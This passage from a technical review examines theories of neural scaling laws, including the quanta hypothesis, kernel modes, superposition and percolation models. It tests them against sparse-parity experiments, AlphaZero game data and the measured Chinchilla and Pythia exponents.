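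The theory is harder to test when nobody has measured the dimension independently. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports a data-scaling exponent of about 0.54 for models of molecules and uses the theory to infer a low-dimensional manifold. If the exponent equals 4/d, the dimension d would be about 7. But any exponent can be converted into a dimension this way, so the result is an interpretation of the exponent and doesn't test the theory.

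### Kernels and the order of modes

A second family of theories starts from networks so wide that training barely changes their internal features. Such a network behaves like a linear model that learns only how to weight a fixed set of features. Fitting such a model is called kernel regression, after the kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs' features are.

The kernel determines a set of modes, which are independent patterns that add up to the target function. For inputs on a circle, the modes are typically waves of increasing frequency. Each mode has an eigenvalue, λ_k, and the model needs fewer examples to learn modes with larger eigenvalues. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) showed how to calculate the average learning curve from the eigenvalues.

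If the eigenvalues follow a power law, so does the loss. In Bahri and colleagues' version, λ_k is k^(−(1+α_K)), and the loss falls as D^(−α_K) in data and N^(−α_K) in parameters. For steep spectra, they use an approximation in which a model with D examples has learned the first D modes, and its loss is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. This sum has the same form as the step theory's sum over missing quanta. Michaud and colleagues also compare their division of the error among quanta to the kernel theory's division among modes.

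The two theories have different exponents for data because an example carries different information in each. In kernel regression, every noise-free example gives an equation that involves all the modes, so D examples can determine about D modes. In the quanta theory, an example helps the network learn only the quantum it uses, and most examples use quanta that the network has already learned. The exponent for data in the quanta theory is therefore α/(α+1) instead of α.

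Modes also go from unlearned to learned in order, which blurs the line between gradual and discrete theories. Simon and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, define the learnability of a mode, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of it the model recovers. Modes compete for a fixed budget, because the learnabilities add up to the number of examples if there is no regularisation (a penalty on large weights). For kernel regression, the learnability of mode k is approximately

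λ_k / (λ_k + κ)

where κ is whatever value makes the total come out right. Modes with eigenvalues well above κ are almost fully learned, and those well below it are almost untouched. Adding examples lowers κ, which passes the eigenvalues one after another, largest first.

A network in the quanta theory also works down a ranked list, so the theories differ mainly in how wide the transition is. With α_K = 0.4, a mode's learnability rises from 5% to 95% as the data grow 67-fold. In Hutter's model, the chance that the learner knows a feature rises by the same amount over a 58-fold increase. A quantum with a threshold of 100 examples needs only a 1.4-fold increase. Another difference is that a mode usually contributes a little to the prediction on nearly every input, while a quantum makes a large difference to a few predictions and none to the rest.

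In this account, the power law must be in the features. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, put one into artificial data and passed the data through random features. The resulting spectrum followed the power law only up to the number of features or examples, whichever was smaller, much as parameters and data limit the number of quanta. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) works out how random projections and nonlinear layers affect such a power law. Bahri and colleagues also connect the spectrum to geometry. For a smooth kernel on a d-dimensional manifold, eigenvalues must fall with rank k at least as fast as k^(−(1+t/d)), where t measures smoothness. For typical kernels they fall at about that rate, so the manifold itself can produce the power law.

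The main objection is that language models change their features during training. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) points out that these models learn to represent syntax and meaning, and concludes that theories that assume fixed features offer limited guidance.

However, gradual theories can relax that assumption. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) analyses a model whose features adapt during training. If the loss would fall as t^(−β) with fixed features, where β is below 1, it falls approximately as t^(−2β/(1+β)) with adaptive ones. This raises an exponent of 0.1 to about 0.18, without any abrupt steps in learning. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), which keeps its features fixed, produces different exponents for model size and training time. The sum at the start of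 the section shows how this can happen. If the weight of component k falls as k^(−(a+1)) and its learning rate falls as k^(−b), the loss falls as N^(−a) in parameters and t^(−a/b) in time. These exponents match those of the quanta hypothesis only if b = a + 1.

### Too many features in too few dimensions

A language model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. Typical widths are at most a few thousand, but vocabularies contain more than fifty thousand tokens, and the model must also represent more abstract concepts. It can fit all these features into m dimensions through superposition, giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how these overlaps affect the loss.

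Their toy model receives a long list of features, most of them absent in any one example. It compresses the list into m numbers and is trained to reconstruct the original from them. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. A training setting shrinks or lengthens the feature vectors, so the researchers could choose the amount of superposition without changing the data.

With weak superposition, the most frequent features each get their own dimension and the model doesn't represent the others. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the unrepresented features. If the frequency of the k-th most common feature is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the loss falls as m^(−α), where m is the number of dimensions. The quanta theory gives the same result, with quanta in place of features. When Liu and colleagues used frequencies that fell exponentially or linearly, the loss no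 longer followed a power law.

With strong superposition, the model represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. If you pack far more than m unit vectors into m dimensions, they can't all have squared overlaps smaller than about 1/m. So the loss falls as 1/m, and it did so for power-law, exponential and linear feature frequencies. Only steep power laws changed the exponent. Liu and colleagues found that the exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and 2α, but they did not derive this rule.

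In the weak regime, a larger model acquires features that a smaller one lacks. In the strong regime, both models have the same features, but the larger one represents them with less interference. Doubling the width in this regime halves the interference without any feature suddenly appearing.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as the features and found that the squared overlaps between the models' output vectors for different tokens fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as a power of m, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows as about m^2.52, so a measured exponent of 0.35 for parameters corresponds to 0.88 for width.

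This is good evidence that real models are in superposition, and the exponents are close to the prediction. It is weaker evidence that interference causes the scaling law. The toy model has no transformer layers, which do most of the processing, and Liu and colleagues don't know how the loss from those layers depends on depth. They argue that in well-proportioned models this loss should fall at a rate similar to that of the loss from interference. They also did not study how the loss scales with data or training time.

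### Predicting the exponent from text

In most of the theories so far, the exponent depends on a quantity that is hard to measure in real text, such as how often a quantum is used or the dimension of a manifold. Cagnetta and colleagues instead predict the exponent for data from two properties of the text that they can estimate.

The first is how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. In their data, the strength of the correlation between tokens n positions apart falls roughly as n^(−β). A model can't make use of a correlation that is too weak to detect in its training data, and the sampling noise in D tokens is proportional to D^(−1/2). Setting the two equal gives the furthest distance at which earlier tokens are useful, the prediction horizon:

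n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The second property is how much additional context helps. Let H_n be the lowest possible loss for a predictor that sees only the previous n tokens. H_n approaches its limit as n^(−γ). If a model quickly learns to make full use of everything within its horizon, its loss is close to H_n at n = n*, so

α_D = γ/(2β)

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles.

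| Text | γ | β | Predicted α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

When GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers were trained from scratch on different amounts of text, the slopes agreed with the predictions within the uncertainties over most of the range. The learning curves for each context length n were very different, but they fell approximately onto one curve when the data was rescaled by n^(2β) and the loss by n^(−γ).

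The strength of this test is that none of its constants come from fitting the learning curve. Estimating γ did require trained models, since counting every possible context is infeasible, but the estimate came from how loss varied with context length, not with the amount of data. Several architectures, including one that isn't a transformer, gave consistent values.

The theory assumes that learning within the horizon is fast. Otherwise, leftover error on short contexts would set the slope, as in the sum at the start of the section. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the leftover error did fall faster than the overall loss. They expect the assumption to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks. Their experiments reached horizons of only a few tens of tokens, and on WikiText the correlations follow a different power law at longer distances.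 Current models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more, and nobody knows whether the same formula holds at that scale.

This account needs two power laws in the data. As in the quanta hypothesis, models cross thresholds in order, and here each distance has its own data threshold. For TinyStories, doubling the horizon takes about 3.4 times as much data and removes about 20% of the reducible loss. Unlike in the quanta hypothesis, crossing a threshold gives the model access to slightly more distant context rather than an indivisible skill, and the loss for each context length falls smoothly.

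### Power laws from data without power laws

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether a smooth scaling curve requires a power law in the data. They generated a random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 links, and trained two-layer transformers on random walks through it. Each node is a token, and the walk always moves to a randomly chosen neighbour. All nodes have similar numbers of neighbours, about 13 on average, so no token is much more common than the rest. Correlations along the walk fade exponentially. The transformers only have to learn that the next token depends on the current one alone, and which nodes are neighbours.

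The loss still followed a power law closely. The power-law fit had a squared error about 7 times smaller than the best exponential fit for parameters, and 24 times smaller for data. Barkeshli and colleagues then made the sequences gradually more like real text. They started with a bigram model, which picks each token using only the one before it, and moved on to text generated by small transformers.

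| Training sequences | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on the random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Bigram model of web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

These are averages over many fits, all for two-layer transformers. Adding a power law to the graph, by giving a few nodes very many links, made little difference to the results.

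The first row is a problem for the view that power-law losses must come from power-law frequencies. If each link were a quantum, the network would have about 53,000 almost equally common quanta to learn. The step theory would then predict that the loss falls in a straight line as parameters grow, and that it plateaus and then drops sharply as data grow. The row is also hard to explain with the manifold account, because Barkeshli and colleagues see no obvious manifold in sequences of arbitrary tokens.

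Simple counting explains part of the result. A learner that estimates each transition by counting how often it occurs has an excess loss proportional to 1/D, because its random errors average out. This gradual improvement is called variance-limited scaling. But the transformers' exponent for data was 0.75, not 1, and Barkeshli and colleagues don't offer a mechanism for that exponent or the one for parameters. They suggest that power laws might develop in the network's internal activity even when the data have none.

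The random-graph results also call for caution because they depended on careful searches for good training settings, and the fitted exponents changed with the range of sizes included in the fit. Barkeshli and colleagues acknowledge that better optimisation at each model size might remove the power law in parameters altogether, since small models often fail because training doesn't find a good solution, not because they lack capacity. The experiment shows that a convincing power law can appear without one in the data, but not that the much smaller exponents of large language models arise in the same way.

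Scaling with training time may need a separate explanation. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) argues that neither superposition nor the random-graph results account for the small exponent in time. It attributes the slow progress to the shape of next-token distributions, which usually put most of their probability on a few tokens, and to the nonlinear way networks produce probabilities. It predicts an exponent of 1/3. If this is right, part of the power law in a training curve comes from how slowly a network sharpens its predictions rather than from the order in which it learns different things.

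### Clusters or one manifold

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives both a discrete and a continuous regime from one model of the data. The model uses ideas from percolation theory, the study of the clusters that form when neighbouring points on a grid are connected at random.

Each point on Brill's grid is a possible input. Two neighbouring points are connected if the same function gives the right answer for both, and p is the share of neighbouring pairs that are connected. A cluster is therefore a region of inputs that one function can handle. When p is small, the clusters are small and separate, but above a critical value, p_c, one cluster contains most of the data.

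At p_c, cluster sizes follow a power law, which is derived here rather than assumed. If the data have at least six dimensions, the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to k^(−2). Larger clusters matter for more predictions, so the clusters' functions play the role of quanta, with α = 1. Below p_c, the largest clusters become much rarer, but the sizes of the others follow the same power law. Above p_c, the giant cluster acts as a single manifold, and Sharma and Kaplan's account applies.

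Even in the discrete regime, a network doesn't learn a cluster in one step. Each cluster is a manifold of its own, with a dimension d of about 4, and a network that devotes n_k units of capacity to it reduces its loss as n_k^(−c/d). The constant c is about 2 for a learner that fits constant pieces and 4 for one that fits sloping pieces. An ideal network spends each additional unit of capacity wherever it lowers the loss most. This leaves two limiting cases:

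- If c/d is much larger than α, the network fits each cluster quickly, and the loss depends on how many clusters it has reached. The exponent for parameters is α, as in the quanta hypothesis.
- If c/d is much smaller than α, the network spends most of its capacity on the details of the largest clusters. The exponent is c/d, as in the manifold account.

Data scaling has the same two cases, with α/(α+1) in place of α.

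Brill tested the formulas with a form of nearest-neighbour regression on simulated clusters. The losses over 50 random seeds matched the predictions well, after adjusting for how many examples each cluster took to learn. This confirms the formulas for a simple learner that is given each input's cluster, which a neural network would have to learn.

The comparison with language models is looser. Brill thinks language may be at or below the critical point, because research on word meanings across languages has found almost disconnected clusters of related concepts. In that case, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.5 for data, while a reanalysis of the Chinchilla results found 0.37. For parameters, it predicts 1 if every parameter counts as a unit of capacity, or about 0.39 if capacity grows with width, compared with a measured 0.35. Brill treats the predictions as limits for an ideal learner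 and takes the gap between the predicted and measured data exponents to mean that more efficient learning is possible. A measured exponent would therefore refute the theory only if it were clearly above the prediction.

The model has no mechanism that moves p towards p_c. Brill argues that p is near p_c because people choose datasets worth learning from. If p is far below p_c, almost every input is a special case that a network can only memorise, and if p is far above it, the manifold has so many dimensions that learning is extremely slow.

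At the critical point, α = 1, and a network that fits sloping pieces also has c/d = 1. This puts the network on the boundary between the two regimes, where learning new small clusters and learning finer detail in the large ones both reduce the loss.

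## Experiments on synthetic tasks with known skills

In a synthetic task, the experimenter chooses the skills and how often each one comes up, so there is no need to guess the use frequencies or search a network for its quanta. The experimenter can plot the loss on each skill separately, see whether the losses drop suddenly and in what order, and compare the slope of the total loss with the theory. Most of these experiments use variations on one small puzzle.

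### Sparse parity

In sparse parity, the input is a random string of n bits, and the answer depends on the same k of them every time. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those k bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the string has eight bits and the answer depends on the second, third and seventh. In the string 10110010 those bits are 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is 0. Changing any one of those three bits flips the answer, and the other five have no effect. The network is trained only on strings and their answers, so it has to learn which bits matter.

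A network that uses only two of the puzzle's three relevant bits does no better than guessing, because the third is as likely to be 0 as 1. With 100 bits there are 161,700 possible sets of three, and only one of them predicts the answer. Barak and colleagues, whose work Michaud and colleagues extended, found that a network's loss on this problem stays on a plateau and then drops sharply, although the network makes some internal progress during the plateau that the loss doesn't show.

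### Five hundred parities with different frequencies

Michaud and colleagues combined 500 of these puzzles, or subtasks, into one dataset, which they called multitask sparse parity. Each input starts with 500 control bits, exactly one of which is 1, and the position of that 1 identifies the subtask to solve. The remaining 100 bits are task bits, and each subtask uses its own random set of three. In a miniature version, the control bits might be 0100, which selects the second subtask, and the task bits 101101. If the second subtask uses the first, fourth and sixth task bits, the answer is 1, because all three are 1 and three is odd.

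The frequency of the i-th subtask was proportional to i^(−1.4), so α was 0.4. The most common subtask made up about 35% of the examples, or about 6,900 in a training batch of 20,000. The rarest made up about one in 17,000, so a batch contained about one example of it on average.

The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, which gave them roughly 6,000 to 300,000 parameters, and trained for up to 200,000 steps. To study the effect of dataset size, Michaud and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

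During training, the loss on each subtask followed a reverse-S curve, with a plateau and then a drop towards zero. The drops came at different times, and the mean loss fell smoothly. Each subtask also had a rough network size, and a rough amount of data, below which networks failed to learn it and above which they succeeded. Networks tended to learn common subtasks first, and the mean loss looked like a power law in parameters, data and steps.

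The curve for parameters was the noisiest. Michaud and colleagues suspect that a network's random starting point influences which subtasks it learns. Their experiments on data all used the same random seed and network size, so this source of noise would not have appeared in them.

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derived the theory's exponents for this task from a model in which each skill is a product of parameters. After calibration on one skill, the model also predicted when a small network would learn the next four.

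### Where the exponents miss

The measured exponents did not match the theory precisely on any of the three axes. The theory assumes that the time to learn a subtask is proportional to 1/p_k. Michaud and colleagues counted a subtask as learned once its loss fell below 0.1 bits, and found that learning time was proportional to p_k^(−0.81). The hundredth subtask should take about 630 times as long to learn as the first according to the theory, but about 185 times as long according to the measured relationship. Because the networks learned rare subtasks sooner than expected, the mean loss fell faster than predicted, with an exponent α_S of about 0.45 instead of 0.29.

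The faster learning explains less than half of that gap. Putting p_k^(−0.81) into the derivation gives α_S = 0.4/(0.81 × 1.4), or 0.35. The rest may arise because the derivation assumes infinitely many quanta, while this task has only 500. The share of predictions still missing their quantum is therefore proportional to n^(−0.4) − 500^(−0.4), which falls more and more steeply on a log-log plot as n approaches 500. A slope of 0.35 would steepen to about 0.45 once the network had learned ten subtasks, and to 0.59 once it had learned fifty.

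The theory predicts that the scaling exponent for parameters, α_N, equals α. When Michaud and colleagues varied α, the measured α_N was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. Reaching the end of the list of skills only makes curves steeper, so it can't explain the low values. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a larger network may be easier to train, as well as having room for more skills.

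The data exponent α_D was well above α/(α+1) for small α. Michaud and colleagues think this is related to early stopping, the practice of ending a run when the test loss is at its lowest. The networks would have learned more subtasks if training had continued. When the count included those later subtasks, the number learned grew approximately as D^(1/(α+1)). This agrees with the threshold rule, even though the slope of the loss did not match the prediction. The finite list of subtasks also steepens the curve most when α is small, so early stopping may not be the only cause.

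The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, also affects the scaling exponents. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that the 1/p_k rule makes sense for plain gradient descent, in which a skill that is half as common contributes half as much to the updates. Michaud and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients and so partly offsets the disadvantage of rare skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* repeated the experiment with four settings of Adam, and the exponents for both steps and parameters changed with the setting. For the settings that performed best, both exponents tended to lie between α/(α+1) and α, the value for a learner that masters skills one at a time. The use frequencies therefore can't be read directly from a measured exponent, even in a task where each prediction needs exactly one skill.

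### Skills that build on other skills

The 500 subtasks were independent, so learning one did not help with another. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (*On the creation of narrow AI*, 2025) call this one of the main limitations of the task. In their version, several control bits can be on at once, and the answer is the parity of all the task bits that the active subtasks use. They trained networks on four subtasks of four bits each and on the composite of all four, a parity of 16 bits.

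When the training data contained the five kinds of example in equal proportions, 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers learned the composite within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. When the data contained only the composite, none of 40 networks learned it within 2 billion. One explanation is that the first layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them, so the last step is no harder than a parity of four bits. But 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer also learned the composite from the mixed data, though much more slowly, so mixed training must also help in some other way.

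Frequency alone can't explain this result. The composite was exactly as common as each of its parts, yet the networks learned it later. Removing the parts made the composite a larger share of the data, but the networks then did not learn it at all.

The learning-time formula of Minniti and colleagues, difficulty divided by frequency, allows for such cases because difficulty depends on what the network already knows. They call a quantum's use frequency its demand, p, and its difficulty its conditional complexity, κ. Among the quanta currently within reach, the network should next learn the one with the largest

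priority = p / κ

Suppose skill A has a demand of 2% and a complexity of 4, skill B has a demand of 3% and a complexity of 30, and skill C has a demand of 1% and a complexity of 4. A comes first, despite being rarer than B, because its priority is 0.5 and B's is 0.1. If knowing A cuts B's complexity to 3, B's priority rises to 1 and B overtakes C, whose priority is 0.25. The rule therefore gives the order A, B, C, whereas frequency alone would give B, A, C.

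The rule can predict the order in which skills are learned only if you can estimate conditional complexity without looking at the learning times. In an artificial task you can at least control it, for example through the number of bits in a parity or the steps needed to reach an answer, but nobody has a comparable measure for skills in ordinary text.

### Hierarchical sparse parity

Minniti and colleagues tested these ideas on hierarchical sparse parity, which arranges parities in trees. Every node of a tree has its own small set of bits. The answer at the root is the parity of the root's bits. At any other node, the answer is the NAND of the parent's answer and the parity of the node's own bits. NAND gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. The network receives the bits, a label for the node, and the answer, but never the tree.

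The first experiment used a flat set of 64 separate two-bit parity tasks, with no hierarchy. Each task's frequency was proportional to one over its rank, so this run tests the order and abruptness of learning, not the exponents. The losses on individual tasks dropped sharply at different times. The weighted mean loss combined only these drops, but its own drop was 22.6 times broader than the median drop for a single task.

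The model tended to learn more frequent tasks first. The Spearman rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean that the model learned the tasks strictly in order of frequency. The correlation was −0.77 and −0.71 with two other seeds, and −0.71 and −0.63 in two runs that assigned the frequencies to different parities. All these tasks were parities of two bits, so the imperfect correlations show that factors other than frequency affect learning time even when the skills look equally hard.

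Another experiment used 32 tasks that each needed two quanta. One was a single bit that only that task used, and the other was a three-bit parity that eight tasks shared. The answer was the NAND of the two, which makes the expected losses easy to calculate:

- A network with neither quantum can only use the fact that the answer is 1 three quarters of the time. Its loss is 0.81 bits.
- With one of the quanta, the network is certain of the answer whenever that input is 0. Otherwise the answer is a coin toss, so the average loss is 0.5 bits.
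- With both quanta, the loss is zero.

In the task that Minniti and colleagues highlight, the network learned the private bit by step 750. The loss then stayed near 0.5 bits for more than 10,000 steps, until the network learned the shared parity and the loss collapsed. The shared parity was also useful to seven other tasks, but a three-bit parity is much harder to find than a single bit. This result comes from one task in one run. Minniti and colleagues acknowledge that the plateau doesn't prove that the network computes the answer from those two parts.

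Discrete skills can produce a gradual-looking curve if the loss falls in a staircase. A prediction that depended on 20 quanta could have 20 small steps, which would be hard to tell from a smooth decline. This makes the quanta hypothesis more flexible, but also harder to refute by looking at the loss on one token.

Networks can learn the same functions in more than one way. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on trees with only two levels and changed how often children appeared in the data compared with parents. Three runs gave 96 parent-child pairs. When children were 1.1 times as frequent as parents, the networks learned the parent first in every pair. At twice the frequency they learned the child first in 7 pairs, and at five times the frequency in 73. In those pairs the networks probably learned the child's answer without building on the parent's. So the list of quanta depends on the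 mixture of data as well as on the functions.

In a larger hierarchy of 60 nodes, learning time scaled as frequency to the power −0.98, close to the −1 that the simple rule requires. Each additional level of depth increased learning time by only about 14%. This result doesn't show that networks had to learn parent nodes before their children.

Minniti and colleagues chose task frequencies that should produce particular scaling exponents, then compared those exponents with the measured slopes. To test scaling with parameters, they trained networks of ten widths on 504 tasks. To test scaling with data, they tracked one large network for each value of α on 4,088 tasks and fitted only the middle of the curve, between an early and a late plateau. They then fitted each half of that middle section separately.

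| | α = 0.20 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.339 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, predicted slope | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.339 |
| Parameters, fitted slope | 0.203 | 0.259 | 0.320 |
| Data, predicted slope | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.253 |
| Data, fitted slope | 0.183 | 0.253 | 0.288 |
| Data, earlier half of the window | 0.188 | 0.284 | 0.434 |
| Data, later half of the window | 0.107 | 0.153 | 0.116 |

The errors for parameters are 1.4%, 3.5% and 5.7%, much smaller than in the original experiment. But all the networks used the same seed, and some temporarily forgot tasks late in training. For α = 0.339, Minniti and colleagues therefore used results from earlier training steps for three of the ten networks, under a rule they adopted after seeing the failures.

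The errors for data are 9.9%, 26.7% and 13.7%, but these understate the mismatch with the theory, because each slope is above the prediction in the earlier half of the window and well below it in the later half. For α = 0.339, the slope falls by almost a factor of four. A straight line fits the whole window fairly well (R² of about 0.90), but the curve doesn't have one constant exponent, so different endpoints would give a different estimate. The evidence here for a data exponent of α/(α+1) is therefore weaker than the fitted lines suggest.

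### Frequencies that come from the rules of a game

In all these tasks, the experimenter chose the power law. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found one that nobody had imposed. They counted how often each board position occurred in games of Connect Four and Pentago played by AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a board game by playing against itself. Frequency fell roughly as rank to the power −0.8 to −1.0.

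Much of the power law in how often positions occur comes from the branching of the game, as Minniti and colleagues propose for skills. Each move multiplies the number of possible positions and divides the frequency of each one by about the same factor, so a position's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank. Games of random moves also produced a power law, so it doesn't depend on good play.

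The networks predicted frequent positions best. In Connect Four this is surprising, because the most frequent positions come early in the game and are the hardest to evaluate by searching ahead. The time a conventional solver needs falls exponentially with frequency rank. Positions that are hard for a solver may not be equally hard for a network, but frequency apparently mattered more than difficulty.

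The quanta theory implies that the loss is low up to some rank, which depends on the size of the network, and high beyond it. However, Neumann and Gros found that the loss rose smoothly with rank. They think this is probably because positions aren't independent quanta, since what a network learns about one position helps it with similar ones. That is plausible, but it means the experiment supports learning in order of frequency, not learning in discrete units. The exponents can't test the theory directly either, because α would be zero or less, as with word counts, and the theory's formula doesn't apply there.

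Neumann and Gros varied the frequencies by changing AlphaZero's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses moves. Lowering the temperature after training made the tail of the frequency curve steeper and also changed the exponent that relates playing strength to network size. The quality of the move choices didn't deteriorate in this range, so they conclude that the change in frequencies caused the change in scaling. However, the relation between the tail's steepness and the scaling exponent wasn't the straight line that the quanta theory implies, and at the lowest temperatures a few popular lines of play made up 75 to 90% of all positions. The experiment also changed only the games used to test the networks, not the games used to train them.

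Two other games, Oware and Checkers, went against the theory, as playing strength grew with network size up to a point and then declined. Pieces are removed from the board in these games, so the same few late positions occur in many matches. In Oware, larger networks predicted late positions better and early positions worse. The largest network learned the early positions and then partly forgot them, whereas in the quanta theory a larger network keeps the common skills and adds rarer ones. Neumann and Gros suspect that the results differ from the theory because the right answers for early positions keep changing as AlphaZero improves, which doesn't happen with a fixed body of text.

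### Invented skills inside real text

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, planted artificial skills in the training data of real language models. They used OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. They picked 100 tokens at random and built two tasks from them. One was to compare two of the tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was to add them in modular arithmetic. Examples were three tokens long and appeared at frequencies from about 1,000 per batch to one in every ten batches.

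Models learned the comparison task earlier when it was more frequent, and only the larger models learned the rare versions. They also solved pairs that had not appeared in training, so they had not just memorised the examples. This shows that imposed frequencies affect the order of learning when the task is mixed into ordinary text, as well as in networks trained only on parities.

The timing of the examples also mattered. When Huang and colleagues inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in every batch, the model ended with a higher loss on the task, although the total number of examples was the same. The quanta theory's rules for data and steps depend only on frequency, so they don't account for this difference. Huang and colleagues attribute it to forgetting. In a small model, updates from ordinary text overwrite what the model has just learned about a rare task, while a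 large model keeps more of it until the next examples arrive. On this view, a small model may miss rare skills because common ones keep displacing them, even if it could learn each rare skill on its own.

Their mathematical version of the argument uses 32 regression tasks whose frequencies follow a power law. Each task has many features of different strengths, and the best network of a given width keeps the features with the largest product of task frequency and feature strength. This ranking resembles the one in the quanta theory, but here performance on a task can improve one feature at a time, as in the gradual theories.

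Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into web text. With the mixture held fixed, small models remembered almost nothing about these people, but above a critical model size, accuracy rose rapidly to more than 60%. This jump is consistent with the quanta theory. All the biographies were equally common, so their facts would be next to one another in the theory's ranking, and a model large enough to learn the first would need to be only somewhat larger to learn the rest.

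The learning times are harder to explain with the original theory. For a model with 70 million parameters, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy was at first proportional to one over the biographies' share of the data, as the simple rule predicts. Below a 40% share, it grew much faster, perhaps faster than exponentially. At a share of 20%, the model still remembered almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. A fixed threshold of examples can't explain that if the model learned the same facts from fewer repetitions when biographies made up more of the data. Gu and colleagues explain it as a competition for capacity, in which a model stores the biographies only if doing so reduces its total loss more than using the same capacity for web text would. Capacity and frequency therefore interact, while the original theory treats them as separate limits.

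### What the designer of the task supplies

Experiments on multitask sparse parity show that the proposed mechanism is possible. When subtask frequencies follow a power law, ordinary networks with standard training can make a series of abrupt gains that add up to an approximate power law in the loss. This was previously only a theoretical argument, and it could have failed if, for example, networks had learned all the subtasks together or in no particular order.

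But the designer of the task built in the power law, the division into separate skills, and much of the abruptness. Parity is an extreme case because knowing only part of the rule doesn't improve predictions. Many language skills lower the loss even when partly learned. For example, a model that knows only that the next word is probably a noun has a lower loss than one that doesn't. Minniti and colleagues concede that a network may be able to learn a parity in one coordinated change, and that more complex skills may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines.

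Whether the frequencies of the skills determine the exponent can depend on the task. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* examines artificial data generated by a hierarchy of rules whose frequencies follow a power law. If the network classifies whole examples, the error eventually falls with the exponent α/(α+1), as in the quanta theory. If it predicts the next token, as a language model does, the loss follows a power law even when all the rules are equally common, and changing their frequencies affects the details of the curve but not its eventual exponent.

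## Do measured scaling exponents fit the theory?

Nobody can set or look up the use frequencies for real text. But the quanta hypothesis derives every exponent from the same α, so two measured exponents are enough to test it. The exponent for data should be α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N), and the exponent for training steps should be the same. Most published fits miss this prediction, some too high and some too low.

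### Measured and predicted values

The best-known measurements come from Kaplan and colleagues and from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained over 400 transformers at DeepMind and used the results to design a model called Chinchilla. They fitted the Chinchilla law, in which parameters and data contribute separate terms above a floor E:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^(α_N) + B/D^(α_D)

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted this law to 240 data points recovered from a published plot. For training steps, Michaud and colleagues measured the slopes of training curves for Pythia, a family of open language models.

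| Measurements | α_N | Measured exponent for data or steps | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, data | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.071 |
| Chinchilla, original fit, data | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Chinchilla, refit, data | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, steps | 0.083 | 0.037 to 0.06 | 0.077 |

Among fits with data exponents of that size, the original Chinchilla fit comes closest to the prediction in absolute terms, but that fit was faulty. In the refit, both exponents have standard errors of about 0.02, so if the errors are independent, the measured α_D is 4.7 standard errors above the prediction. Under the theory, an α_D of 0.37 would require an α_N of 0.58.

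The Pythia exponents are instead too low to fit the theory, possibly because a model's training curve flattens as it approaches the lowest loss a model of its size can reach. Michaud and colleagues also compared exponents from many earlier studies and found them too messy to support or contradict the theory.

### Why exponents are hard to estimate

The original Chinchilla fit was wrong because the fitting program stopped too early. The program adjusts five constants until the error stops improving, but Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the error over their runs instead of summing it, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it should have. Besiroglu and colleagues had noticed that one reported confidence interval was only 0.001 wide. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. A later reanalysis in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and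 Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) put the width at about 0.045.

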